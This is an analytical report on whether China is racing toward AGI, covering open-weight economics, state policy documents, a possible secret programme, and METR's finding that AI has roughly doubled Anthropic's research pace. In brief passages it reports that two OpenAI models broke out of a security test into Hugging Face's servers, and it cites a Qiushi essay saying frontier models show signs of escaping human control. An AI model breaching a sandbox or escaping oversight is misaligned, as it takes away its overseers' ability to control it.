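But closed models didn't cover their costs either. OpenAI had revenue of about $3.7 billion in 2024 and spent $5 billion on computing power for research and development. Investors made up the difference at all three companies. OpenAI's investors were willing to provide far more, partly because its closed models already had paying customers. Keeping models closed may therefore help a company most by making it easier to raise money.

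Moonshot is the best evidence that a company with open weights can earn enough. By September 2026 it was aiming for annualised sales of $2 billion, according to the headline of a Bloomberg report that Bresnick links to. If pre-training K3 took between 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁵ operations, it would have cost about $14 million to $28 million, assuming each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and costs $2 an hour. If final runs account for 10 to 23 per cent of Moonshot's research computing, as Denain and Wu found at other companies, all its research computing would cost roughly $60 million to $280 million.

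Sales of $2 billion could cover that several times over, although Moonshot also has to pay salaries and serve its customers, and post-training now adds to the cost. The same sales wouldn't have covered the $5 billion OpenAI spent in 2024, and the leading American companies spend much more now. A company that releases open weights may therefore be able to pay for frontier training at China's present scale but not at America's. The $20 million rule in K3's licence also suggests Moonshot didn't want to rely on completely free models.

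ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent can keep paying for models that lose money as long as their other businesses do well. An open release doesn't have to earn them anything directly if it brings in cloud customers or keeps a rival from dominating the market. Alibaba's decision to close Qwen4-Max suggests that the company now wants more direct income from its best model, but it hasn't given that as the reason.

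DeepSeek will be a better test. It still releases its flagship model's weights for free, and its reported second funding round alone is more than 70 times what Zhipu spent on research computing in the year to mid-2025. It doesn't need revenue from customers to fund its next few models, and may have trouble buying enough chips to use all the money. But it now has dozens of outside shareholders, and Yicai Global writes that the market is waiting for commercial results. If DeepSeek starts charging large hosts or keeps its best model closed while it still has plenty of cash, the most likely reason will be that its investors don't expect free models to make money.

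## Whether China is aiming at AGI, and what the state directs

Chinese companies spend tens of billions of dollars a year on AI, but the totals don't show whether they want AGI or only better products, or whether the government shares their goal. It helps to separate what founders say they want, what the Communist Party and the government tell people to do, and what companies and the state spend money and chips on. Claims that "China" is or isn't racing to AGI usually rest on only one of these.

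### What the founders want

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024, "Our destination is AGI." He used the English acronym, so the meaning doesn't depend on translation. *Does China care about AGI?* (Chan, 2026) collects many such statements from Chinese technology leaders. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, went further in autumn 2025, saying that AI "will certainly not stop at AGI" but would surpass people and improve itself.

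Wu's reasons for pursuing AGI are partly commercial. In early 2025 he described AGI as AI with more than 80 per cent of human capabilities. He argued that wages make up half of the world's GDP, so a company that achieved this would create the world's largest industry. ChinaTalk quotes him in *An anon asks the question*, a staged debate between a believer and a sceptic about whether China is racing to AGI.

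Other founders have said similar things. Moonshot's Yang Zhilin called AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years, and Zhipu's Tang Jie has talked about research on superintelligence and how to keep it aligned with human wishes. But Robin Li, who runs Baidu, has said that today's best AI is far from AGI and that nobody yet knows how to get there.

Chinese leaders differ from American ones mainly over timing. Chan notes that they rarely predict AGI within a year or two, and that several expect China to catch up quickly if an American company reaches it first. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, argued in early 2026 that Chinese teams can quickly copy a technical approach once someone has shown that it works, and sometimes improve on it. A company that believes this has less reason to commit all its resources to being first.

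Views may be shifting. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reported in November that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not in superintelligence, though Wu and Tang are exceptions.

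Companies' statements about AGI are weak evidence of their aims on their own, because talking about AGI helps recruit researchers and attract investors. The companies' behaviour is more convincing. Alibaba runs its AI laboratory at a heavy loss, and Moonshot has made its models much larger. Companies that only wanted cheap, useful products could have built them on a competitor's open model. The founders probably do intend to build the most general models they can afford.

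### What the state's documents ask for

The Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), can also mean "general-purpose AI", as opposed to a program that does one job, such as recognising faces. The State Council, China's cabinet, used the term once, in passing, in its 2017 AI plan. The Politburo, a group of the Party's most senior leaders, used it in spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out.

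The Party's newspaper, *People's Daily*, later explained the Politburo's term, general AI, in a way that is close to what many Americans mean by AGI. The passage Chan quotes equates general AI with "strong AI" and describes a system that applies what it has learned to new problems and solves them creatively, as people do. Chan and ChinaTalk's sceptic both think the Politburo probably meant something modest, because the newspaper contrasted general AI with specialised AI. The translation problem is real, but it doesn't show that Chinese officials were thinking only of chatbots.

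| Document | What it contains on general intelligence | What it mainly directs |
|---|---|---|
| "AI Plus" plan, August 2025 | No use of the term | Adoption across the economy |
| 15th Five-Year Plan, March 2026 | A call to explore routes to it, and a plan for a brain-inspired system | Chips, computing, data and adoption |
| Planning agency's statement, November 2026 | No mention in the reported remarks | Applications, safety rules and a new law |
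| *Qiushi* essay, November 2026 | No use of the term, but a warning about an intelligence explosion | Human control and international rules |

The State Council's "AI Plus" plan, *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025), sets targets for new kinds of smart device and AI agent to reach more than 70 per cent adoption by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. It also supports research along several technical paths, more efficient training and faster progress on very large computing clusters. All of this could help a company build AGI, but none of the numerical targets is for model capability.

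**The 15th Five-Year Plan**, the government's main economic plan for 2026 to 2030, calls for "actively exploring pathways towards general AI" in Euclera's English translation. China's state news agency, Xinhua, used the stronger English term in *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026), with the phrase "explore development paths of artificial general intelligence".

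The phrase takes up less than half a sentence in a 140-page document, as a participant in the online discussion *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* pointed out. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), from the newsletter AI Safety in China, reviews all 30 of the plan's references to AI and calls this one the most novel. It also describes the wording as deliberately cautious, because "exploring" implies neither a date nor confidence in any one method.

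The rest of the plan gives a better idea of the government's priorities. The government promises "unconventional measures" to achieve breakthroughs in a list of areas that includes chips, machine tools, basic software and biomanufacturing, but not AI models. AI appears in a separate list of frontier technologies, with quantum technology, biotechnology and new energy. The government promises to build 500,000 mobile-phone base stations, but only to study the feasibility of ultra-large AI computing clusters.

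A second reference to general intelligence is in the part on brain science, where the government says it will "build a brain-inspired general intelligence system". This is a firmer commitment than exploring pathways, but it has no date or budget and comes at the end of a list that is mostly about understanding the brain and treating its diseases.

On 3 November 2026, officials from the National Development and Reform Commission, which oversees economic planning, explained how they would carry out the plan. One of them, Wang Ruomeng, said that practical applications should drive technical innovation, starting with dangerous and unpleasant work such as mining and disaster relief, Yicai reported. Wang also promised faster work on a comprehensive AI law, safety standards for every stage of a system's life, and "sandboxes" in which companies can try out products under lighter rules. Developers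 would have to take more responsibility for reporting accidents and security flaws, according to National Business Daily. Caixin noted the next day that China still has no single national AI law.

Another official, Ren Zhongbao, promised a "whole-of-nation" effort, using extraordinary measures, to achieve breakthroughs in key technologies. Ren was talking about industrial technologies in general, though one would expect similar language in an announcement of an AGI programme.

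On 16 November, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay on global AI governance, under the name Qing Yuan. Qing writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion they could develop goals people didn't intend and might even threaten human survival. Qing wants AI to stay under human control at all times, but doesn't propose slowing its development and asks governments to leave industry room to experiment.

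According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. But some Chinese readers take the phrase for "intelligence explosion" to mean a looser "burst" of intelligence, and the essay may reflect the journal's view rather than a new policy. The warning takes up only one sentence, and most of the essay is about unequal access to AI, slow international negotiations and American export controls. The essay therefore also supports China's diplomatic case for rules that give developing countries more say.

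People who worry about losing control of AGI presumably think it is possible, as believers in a Chinese race to AGI sometimes argue, but that doesn't mean they are trying to build it. An earlier commentary on *Qiushi*'s website, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, shows how the Party's writers combine concern about losing control of AI with support for developing it. It appeared in July, after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a security test and into Hugging Face's servers. The writer mentions AGI only when reporting Elon Musk's fear that it could escape human control, and insists that the answer is to govern AI better, not to refuse to develop it.

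### The case that AGI is central to Beijing's strategy

*AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, published in 2025 by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, makes the strongest version of this case. It argues that Chinese leaders see frontier research and wide adoption as helping each other. Adoption brings in revenue and public support, while frontier research makes the country less dependent on foreign technology. If so, a plan that focuses on using AI in factories and hospitals doesn't show that the leadership is indifferent to AGI.

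This usefully corrects the idea that Beijing must have chosen one or the other. But the Jamestown Foundation also treats texts that don't mention AGI as evidence of AGI ambitions. It takes a 2018 speech by President Xi Jinping to presuppose such ambitions, and it interprets the "AI Plus" adoption targets as a benchmark for "applied AGI". It also cites a ministry's instructions about "general large models", although the ministry was contrasting these with models for particular industries. If documents support the theory whether or not they mention AGI, it is hard to see what could count against it.

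Chan thinks Beijing sees AI as a powerful general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet, which many countries can use and no country wins. Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German institute that studies China, writes in *China's next five-year bet on AI* that Chinese planners see it as more important than that, and unlike any other general-purpose technology. The documents fit Arcesati's description better, because AI runs through nearly every part of economic policy. But Chan is right about AGI in particular, since the government has set dates for adopting AI but none for reaching human-level intelligence.

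### The state-backed institutes

Three institutes do most to connect the state with research on general models.

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) opened in 2018 with support from the city and the Ministry of Science and Technology. In 2021 it announced WuDao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. Tang Jie, a founder of Zhipu, led the work, and Yang Zhilin, who later founded Moonshot, took part, which gave both early experience with very large models. BAAI's work now includes open models and robotics research. The United States added it to its trade blacklist in March 2025.

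The official purpose of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) is to pursue AGI. Song-Chun Zhu, a computer-vision researcher formerly at the University of California, Los Angeles, founded it in 2020. The city government guided its creation, two national ministries backed it, and Peking and Tsinghua universities are its partners. Zhu thinks language models learn too much from data and too little from having goals of their own. In 2024 BIGAI presented Tong Tong, a virtual child that acts in a simulated home and is meant to set itself tasks, such as tidying up.

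The Shanghai AI Laboratory, also founded in 2020, is closer to the mainstream. It trains a family of open language models called InternLM, develops models for scientific research and runs OpenCompass, a set of tests for comparing models.

None of the Chinese models near the top of the main rankings in 2026 came from these institutes. The institutes seem to have mattered more as places to train people and test ideas. The companies now have more money and chips, and many of them employ the institutes' former researchers.

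### Brain-inspired and embodied routes

BIGAI is part of a wider Chinese effort to reach AGI by methods other than ever larger language models. Beijing's city government promised in 2023 to explore new paths to AGI through brain-inspired and embodied systems, and Shanghai listed both in an April 2025 programme.

Brain-inspired research, such as work on spiking neural networks, copies some features of real nervous systems. Units in an ordinary network pass on numbers at every step, but a unit in a spiking network adds up the signals it receives and sends a pulse only when the total reaches a threshold. Units that aren't sending anything use very little energy, at least on chips designed for the purpose. However, spiking networks are harder to train, because the usual training method relies on small changes in a unit's output, and a pulse is all or nothing.

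Embodied AI learns by acting. For example, a robot predicts what will happen when it pushes a cup, then pushes it and adjusts its model if the prediction was wrong. Supporters think a system needs this kind of experience to understand causes and physical objects. Chinese planners also have practical reasons to favour the approach, since the country already makes a lot of robots. Brookings notes that embodied AI is a target industry in the Five-Year Plan. But robots have to collect their data in real time, which is slow, while a language model can start with much of the internet.

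William Hannas and colleagues at Georgetown's CSET have done the most to make Americans take this programme seriously. They examined Chinese scientific papers for *China's Cognitive AI Research* to see whether the research matched the country's stated ambitions, and concluded that it did. They expect the work to help China field robots, make faster decisions, speed up innovation and run influence operations. Their method has an advantage over reading policy documents because scientific papers are evidence that some research has been done.

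CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development*, by Hannas and colleagues, describes an attempt by the city's planners to make AI systems more general by having them learn from real problems in the city. Wuhan has some 2,000 research and high-tech companies and several computing centres. If language models stop improving before they reach AGI, a country that has spent years on other methods could have a large advantage, and American companies might be slow to notice.

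There are several reasons to doubt that the programme matters as much as this suggests:

- **Results.** The best Chinese general models are all large language models. Papers show that researchers are working on other routes, not that the routes lead anywhere. ChinaTalk's sceptic says that AI is "littered with the bones of research agendas" that would have produced AGI if only they had worked.
- **Scale.** CSET gives Wuhan's projected computing capacity for 2025 as 30 exaflops, or 30 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. That is roughly 15,000 H100s if the figure refers to 8-bit numbers, or 30,000 if it refers to 16-bit ones. DeepSeek alone has the equivalent of at least 80,000, on Pilz and Khan's estimate, and doesn't have to share them with a city.
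- **Labels.** Local officials have good reason to describe ordinary projects in fashionable terms. Chan found that "AI" and "general AI" are almost interchangeable in some local documents, which promise the usual support for data, computing and applications.
- **Originality.** American companies and universities also work on robots and brain-inspired chips. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has argued for years that language models alone won't reach human-level intelligence.

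The programme is probably best understood as a hedge. It costs little compared with training frontier models, and its funders don't have to believe it will succeed.

### What the state spends money and chips on

Before DeepSeek became famous, the central government spent little specifically on general AI. A national AI "megaproject" that followed the 2017 plan came to about $300 million, according to ChinaTalk, and paid for dozens of small research projects. A later funding round at the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology included AGI, alongside the metaverse and humanoid robots, and aimed for data centres with 1,024 AI chips by 2025. Even if all the chips were H100s, they would amount to about 1 per cent of DeepSeek's estimated computing power at the end of 2026.

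Much larger sums go to the AI industry in general. In January 2025 the state-owned Bank of China announced a five-year programme worth 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion). The heads of Zhipu and the Shanghai AI Laboratory attended the launch, but the programme covers robots, drones, new materials and biotechnology as well as AI models, and some of it is loans and insurance. The third round of the national chip fund, worth $47 billion, could eventually help every Chinese laboratory, though the government would have military and economic reasons to pay for chips even if it had no interest in AGI.

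AI adoption, the government's clearest priority, may need few chips. Officials named 34 leading smart factories in November 2026, and Xinhua reported that their AI systems process more than 300 million tokens a day. ByteDance's Doubao models were handling about 600,000 times as many in June. Factories also use cameras and other systems whose computing isn't measured in tokens, but on these figures the applications the state favours most take little computing power away from frontier research.

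The largest spending on general models comes from companies. ByteDance alone discussed capital spending of up to $70 billion for 2026, two and a half times the Bank of China's yearly average for the whole industry. So the people who talk most about AGI in China also control most of the money that could fund it.

### How each government steers its companies

Both governments influence AI companies, but with different tools.

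| Tool | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Money | State funds, bank loans, subsidies and procurement | Government contracts |
| Chips | Pressure to buy Chinese ones, limits on imports | Limits on exports |
| Releasing models | Registration and security assessment for public services | No general federal licence |
| Data centres | Central planning of where they go | Faster permits, use of federal land |
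| People and deals | Travel limits, reviews of foreign takeovers | Visas, limits on investment in Chinese AI |

Beijing puts the most pressure on laboratories over chips, even though this makes their work harder. USCC's *China Bulletin* (2026) notes that Chinese leaders had not pressed them as hard over how they train models, including their alleged distillation of American ones. Beijing would probably take a closer interest in those methods if AGI were its main aim.

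Registration can also slow companies down. Baidu had a first version of its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but had to wait months for the government to write its rules and approve a public release. ChinaTalk's sceptic takes this as a sign that Beijing will accept delay for the sake of control. However, a company can keep training better models while it waits for permission to release the last one, so the rules limit products more than research.

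In the "AI Plus" plan, the State Council also asks for better rules for judging state investments in AI, and for more "patient" capital, meaning money from investors who don't need a quick return. This could matter a good deal to laboratories, because managers of state funds can get into trouble for losing public money and so tend to avoid risky projects.

Washington's direct payments to AI companies are small compared with what the companies spend themselves. In July 2025 the Defense Department gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. President Trump also ordered agencies that year to speed up permits for large data centres. The government can still use contracts to put pressure on companies. In early 2026 the department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to allow Claude to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully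 autonomous weapons, and Anthropic sued.

Neither the American nor the Chinese government has told its laboratories to build AGI. The American government has mainly been removing obstacles for companies that had already chosen to race towards it, while the Chinese government does more to steer companies towards its own aims, such as independence in chips and the modernisation of industry.

### Whether there could be a secret programme

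Beijing's actions might differ from its public statements. Americans usually draw a comparison with the Manhattan Project, which secretly built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) recommended that Congress fund a similar programme to reach AGI first.

China can keep such projects quiet. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a secret, government-backed effort in Shenzhen had built a prototype of the extremely complex machines that print the most advanced chips. The team had finished it early that year, so it stayed hidden for months. But the project was about chips, which the Five-Year Plan openly names as a target for unconventional measures, so China's interest in the machines was already public and only the team's progress was secret.

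An AGI programme would be harder to hide if it depended on compute. A programme with as much compute as the average leading American developer, 1.37 million B300-equivalents, would have more than twice as much as the top five Chinese developers combined. At 2 kilowatts each, the chips would need about 2.7 gigawatts, and satellites could see the buildings, cooling equipment and power lines. Chinese companies would also notice that somebody else was getting most of the country's chips.

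A smaller, hidden programme with 100,000 B300-equivalents is possible. It would need about 200 megawatts, which the government could spread over several ordinary-looking data centres. It would take between a quarter and two-fifths of Huawei's estimated output for 2026, or it could use smuggled chips. Epoch AI's range for the number of chips smuggled is wide enough to cover several programmes of this size. But each would have only about 7 per cent of a leading American developer's compute. A programme small enough to hide would therefore need much better methods than anyone has published, or a route to AGI that takes few chips.

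Researchers' publications are another clue to whether China has a secret AGI project. During the Second World War, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and guessed that they were working on a bomb. Leading Chinese AI researchers are still publishing, and DeepSeek marks the names of those who have left in its author lists, so people would probably notice if a large group disappeared.

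Chan lists three other things Beijing would do if it were sprinting to AGI, none of which it was doing in February 2026. It would let in as many of Nvidia's H200 chips as it could get, take over data centres from companies such as Alibaba and Tencent to pool their computing power, and stop laboratories from giving away their best models.

The test about H200s is the strongest, because turning down good chips means giving up computing power. The one about open models is weaker, since a government could encourage companies to publish their models while keeping a better one for itself. On pooling, DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments from Stanford, describes the new controls on data centres as a response to waste. Local governments had rushed to build data centres to meet official targets, often without enough demand. Chinese planners do want a national computing network, which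 can look like centralisation, but they are also encouraging companies to use commercial clouds such as Alibaba's, which would leave more of the country's computing in private hands.

None of this rules out a small classified project, and the Chinese armed forces very likely do some secret AI research. But there is no good evidence of a centralised programme on the scale of the leading American companies' efforts, and a programme that large would very likely have left some.

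### What would show a change of aim

Some of Chan's signs have become harder to interpret since February. Alibaba withheld the weights of Qwen4-Max in November, but it had commercial reasons to do so. State-owned phone companies have bought small stakes in DeepSeek, though Liang still controls it. The new American limits on renting chips abroad may also lead Chinese companies to share the chips they have at home, which from outside would look much like a state programme. In each case it matters who made the decision, because a government order to several companies at once would be a much stronger sign than the same step by one of them.

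Changes in official language could be informative too, because Chinese officials at every level take their priorities from it. The clearest sign would be a target for what models can do by a certain date, in place of the present targets for how many people use them. Adding general AI to the list of technologies that justify unconventional measures would also be significant. More warnings like the one in *Qiushi* wouldn't show much, since a government might issue them whether it wanted to slow AGI down or build it first.

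State spending would be the best evidence of whether the Chinese government is aiming at AGI. If it builds one of the ultra-large computing clusters it is studying, opening it to hospitals, universities and manufacturers would fit present policy, but reserving hundreds of thousands of chips for a single team training a single model would depart from it, especially if Beijing started importing Nvidia's best chips for the purpose.

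## Whether the gap will widen or close

China's position over the next few years depends mostly on its companies, because Beijing isn't running an AGI programme on the scale of the leading American companies' efforts. In 2026 the best Chinese models were one to ten months behind the best American ones, depending on the measure. The main reason to expect the gap to widen is that AI systems now do part of the work of building better ones, which should help the companies with the best models and the most chips. The main reasons to expect it to close are that following costs less than leading, and that American companies may slow down on purpose.

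### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests frontier models, has provided the best evidence so far that AI is speeding up AI research. Between August and October 2026, a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the company's use of AI. METR published the results on 5 November, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises them in detail.

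METR concluded that, on tasks with a clear test of success, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast after October 2025 as it had between March 2024 and that month. METR compared how fast scores rose in the two periods on Anthropic's own version of Epoch's Capabilities Index.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; anything from 1.3 to 3 would not surprise it |
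| Anthropic's models on the index | 1.9 times (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

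METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration in AI progress. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic's models couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on their own, but researchers had seen "signs of life". Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reported that METR also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

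Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic's reason was that it could help other developers move faster. Midway through the project, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. METR took no payment, but one member of the team received a job offer from Anthropic and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

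Anthropic's public account had been more cautious. Its August risk report described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR also read an unpublished version, which gave a central estimate just under two, and calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold. In a stock-market filing in the first week of November, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" a separate threshold, for dramatically faster progress due to AI. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) quotes this but concludes from METR's findings that the company has already crossed that threshold. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but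 had no part in the project and hasn't seen the redacted evidence.

### How the advantage could compound

Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the work researchers do. Cotra explains why with a simple model, in which researchers find better methods at a rate proportional to

√(L × E)

where L is research labour and E is the compute available for experiments. If E stays the same, finding methods twice as fast takes four times as much labour. Better methods are only one source of progress, since larger training runs also contribute, so Cotra estimates that methods would have to improve two to three times as fast to double the total. That takes four to nine times the labour. Researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner, which raises Cotra's estimate to about ten.

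Anthropic's staff informally report that its internal models make them about 12 times as productive. That is close to the figure from Cotra's model, but the model is very rough, and people are poor judges of their own productivity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a more concrete measure. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer at the company added eight times as much code a day to its software as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

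Cotra's formula also illustrates why China's shortage of chips could matter more if AI systems take over research. Suppose two companies have equally good researchers, but one has ten times as much compute. When people do all the research, the larger company has ten times the E but the same L, so it finds improvements √10 ≈ 3.2 times as fast. If AI systems did nearly all the research, and each company could run them in proportion to its chips, L would be ten times as large too, and the larger company would find improvements √(10 × 10) = 10 times as fast, before counting any advantage from better models. The calculation leaves out everything the smaller company can copy, so it overstates how quickly the gap would widen.

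METR's assessment changed some forecasts a lot. *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), gives the latest forecasts from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Barring a deliberate slowdown, they all now expect that 2027 will probably bring an AI system that a company would rather have than a team of the world's best human researchers. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given a less than 4 per cent chance that AI would speed up progress this much by November. Forecasts that change this quickly could easily change again, and one of their simpler methods still points to mid-2028.

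If they are right, the first American company with such a system could pull far ahead of everyone else, including its American competitors. A six-month lag would then matter much more than it does now, because in those six months the leader could make progress that now takes several years.

### Models the public can't use

Most comparisons cover only released models. According to scaling01, Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before Anthropic announced the model and three and a half months before it released the closely related Fable 5 to the public. That version may have differed from the one Anthropic announced.

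The real lag between two laboratories is the public lag, plus the time the American company used its model before releasing it, minus the same period for the Chinese company. If the public lag is five months, and the American company waits three and a half months and the Chinese company waits one, the real lag is seven and a half months. Chinese companies probably wait less, since scaling01 thinks that more thorough safety testing alone adds about a month in America.

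The estimate of Anthropic's pace also depends on whether its unreleased models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at the public models could see one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise a steady rate of progress. Adding the recent internal models makes that interpretation hard to defend and raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 times.

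In July, scaling01 suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back finished models, naming GPT-6 and Fable 5.1, because the release rules were uncertain. GPT-6 Astra was available by October, so the guess was at least plausible. If companies wait longer to release models as they become more dangerous, the gap between released models will increasingly understate the real gap.

Outsiders know much less about unreleased Chinese models, mostly just their names and how late they are. DeepSeek hasn't released V4.1-Pro, and ByteDance's Doubao 2.2 is months overdue. EconoTimes' *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot AI* (2026) reports that Zhipu's GLM-5.5, which was due in November, may not arrive until 2027, and suggests that the time between Moonshot's releases could grow from six months to a year or more. Tencent has announced that its next model will be late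 too. In EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026), Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, blames American chip controls for such delays.

A Chinese company that is late to release a model could already be using it in its own research. But running a large model internally takes chips that these companies need for customers, and the start-ups rely on new releases to attract investors. A Chinese laboratory could well have an internal model a few months ahead of its public one, but there is no good evidence that any has one as strong as the best unreleased American models.

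### Why published lags can miss a widening gap

Suppose a Chinese company is eight months behind an American one and both improve by one unit a month. The American company then doubles its pace to two units a month, while the Chinese company stays at one.

| Months after the speed-up | American level | Chinese level | Gap in capability | Lag in calendar time | Time the Chinese company needs to reach today's American level |
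|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 months | 8 months |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 12 | 8 months | 12 months |
| 8 | 24 | 8 | 16 | 8 months | 16 months |
| 12 | 32 | 12 | 20 | 10 months | 20 months |
| 24 | 56 | 24 | 32 | 16 months | 32 months |

After eight months the gap in capability has doubled, but the lag in calendar time is still eight months. During that period the Chinese company is only passing levels that the American company reached before it sped up. The lag starts to grow once the Chinese company gets to the levels that the American company passed at its new pace. In general, if the American company speeds up by a factor of k, the lag after t months (for t greater than 8) is

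t − (t − 8)/k

With METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers, the lag after a year would be about 9.1 months instead of 10. Few published estimates are precise enough to distinguish the two.

METR dates the acceleration from October 2025, so an eight-month lag would not have started to grow until June 2026. By December the lag would be about 11 months if the American pace had doubled and nearly 10 if it had risen by 1.4 times. Most published lags are shorter. One possible reason is that Chinese companies have sped up too. scaling01 found that the leading Chinese companies had been improving faster than the American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since about autumn 2025.

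If both companies in the example had doubled their pace, the gap in capability would have stayed at eight units, but the lag would have fallen to four months because each unit would take half as long. A shorter lag therefore doesn't prove that Chinese models are catching up in ability, nor does a steady lag prove that they are keeping pace.

### What could close the gap

Besides saving on experiments and sharing published designs, Chinese laboratories can train their models to do well on widely watched tests. But published weights don't reveal everything about how a company trained a model. Rogier Creemers, who studies Chinese technology policy, told DW that Chinese models are "slightly less open in source" than in weights.

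The long-run trend looks good for China. Chow (2026) recalled in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that some experts had put the American lead at three years or more in late 2022. In July 2026, after new models from Moonshot and Alibaba, the lead seemed to have shrunk to weeks. That estimate was too generous to China, since Moonshot's Kimi K3 did much worse on some tests than on others. Alibaba owns the *South China Morning Post*, which published the article.

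Extrapolating the trend gives contradictory answers. In July, scaling01 calculated that Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index. On Epoch's index they would never catch up, because Anthropic was gaining 18 points a year even without Mythos Preview, compared with 16 for Zhipu and 14 for Moonshot. The first forecast has looked weaker since October, when Artificial Analysis moved to harder, mostly private tests and the gap between the best American and Chinese models widened.

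American ideas could also take longer to reach China. If the most valuable methods now come from AI-assisted research inside a few companies that publish little about them, Chinese engineers will have less to copy. They are also losing access to the outputs of American models. Better Chinese chips will help eventually, but on current projections they won't help nearly enough in 2027.

Theft could undo much of this secrecy. Lifland and colleagues predict that if an American company trains an automated researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the instructions for training it and may be able to steal the weights. Theft was also a turning point in the AI Futures Project's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, published in 2025, in which Chinese spies steal a leading American model. Stolen weights would close the gap between the best models almost immediately. China would still have fewer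 chips to run copies of the model, so American companies could do more research with it.

American companies may also slow down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to do so in September, and *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) describes one way it could work. Companies would move most of their compute from improving models to serving customers and safety research, and would disclose how they use it so that an independent auditor could check. Larsen and Dean estimate that capping research into better models at 15 per cent of compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year.

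Such a cap would reduce the American lead in research but probably not remove it. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company uses 64 per cent of its compute to improve models before the cap. If Chinese companies used the same share and American ones had ten times as much compute in total, the cap would cut the American lead in research compute from 10 to 1 to about 2.3 to 1. The remaining lead would be larger if Chinese companies devoted a smaller share to research. This supports Parrack's view that the United States has some room to slow down, though it would have less if China responded by moving more of its chips to research.

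### What Chinese researchers forecast in January

Tsinghua University and Zhipu held the AGI-Next summit in Beijing on 10 January 2026 with several of China's leading AI researchers. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) lists talks by Zhipu's Tang Jie, Moonshot's Yang Zhilin, Alibaba's Lin Junyang and Tencent's Yao Shunyu. One question at the meeting was how likely a Chinese company was to overtake the American leaders within three to five years.

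Lin, who then led Qwen's technical work, answered "Below 20 percent" and called even 20 per cent very optimistic, Liu reports in *China's AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals*. Lin's main reason was compute. He estimated that American laboratories had 10 to 100 times as much as Chinese ones, according to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026). He said that OpenAI and others were putting huge amounts of compute into next-generation research, while serving customers already took up most of what Chinese companies had.

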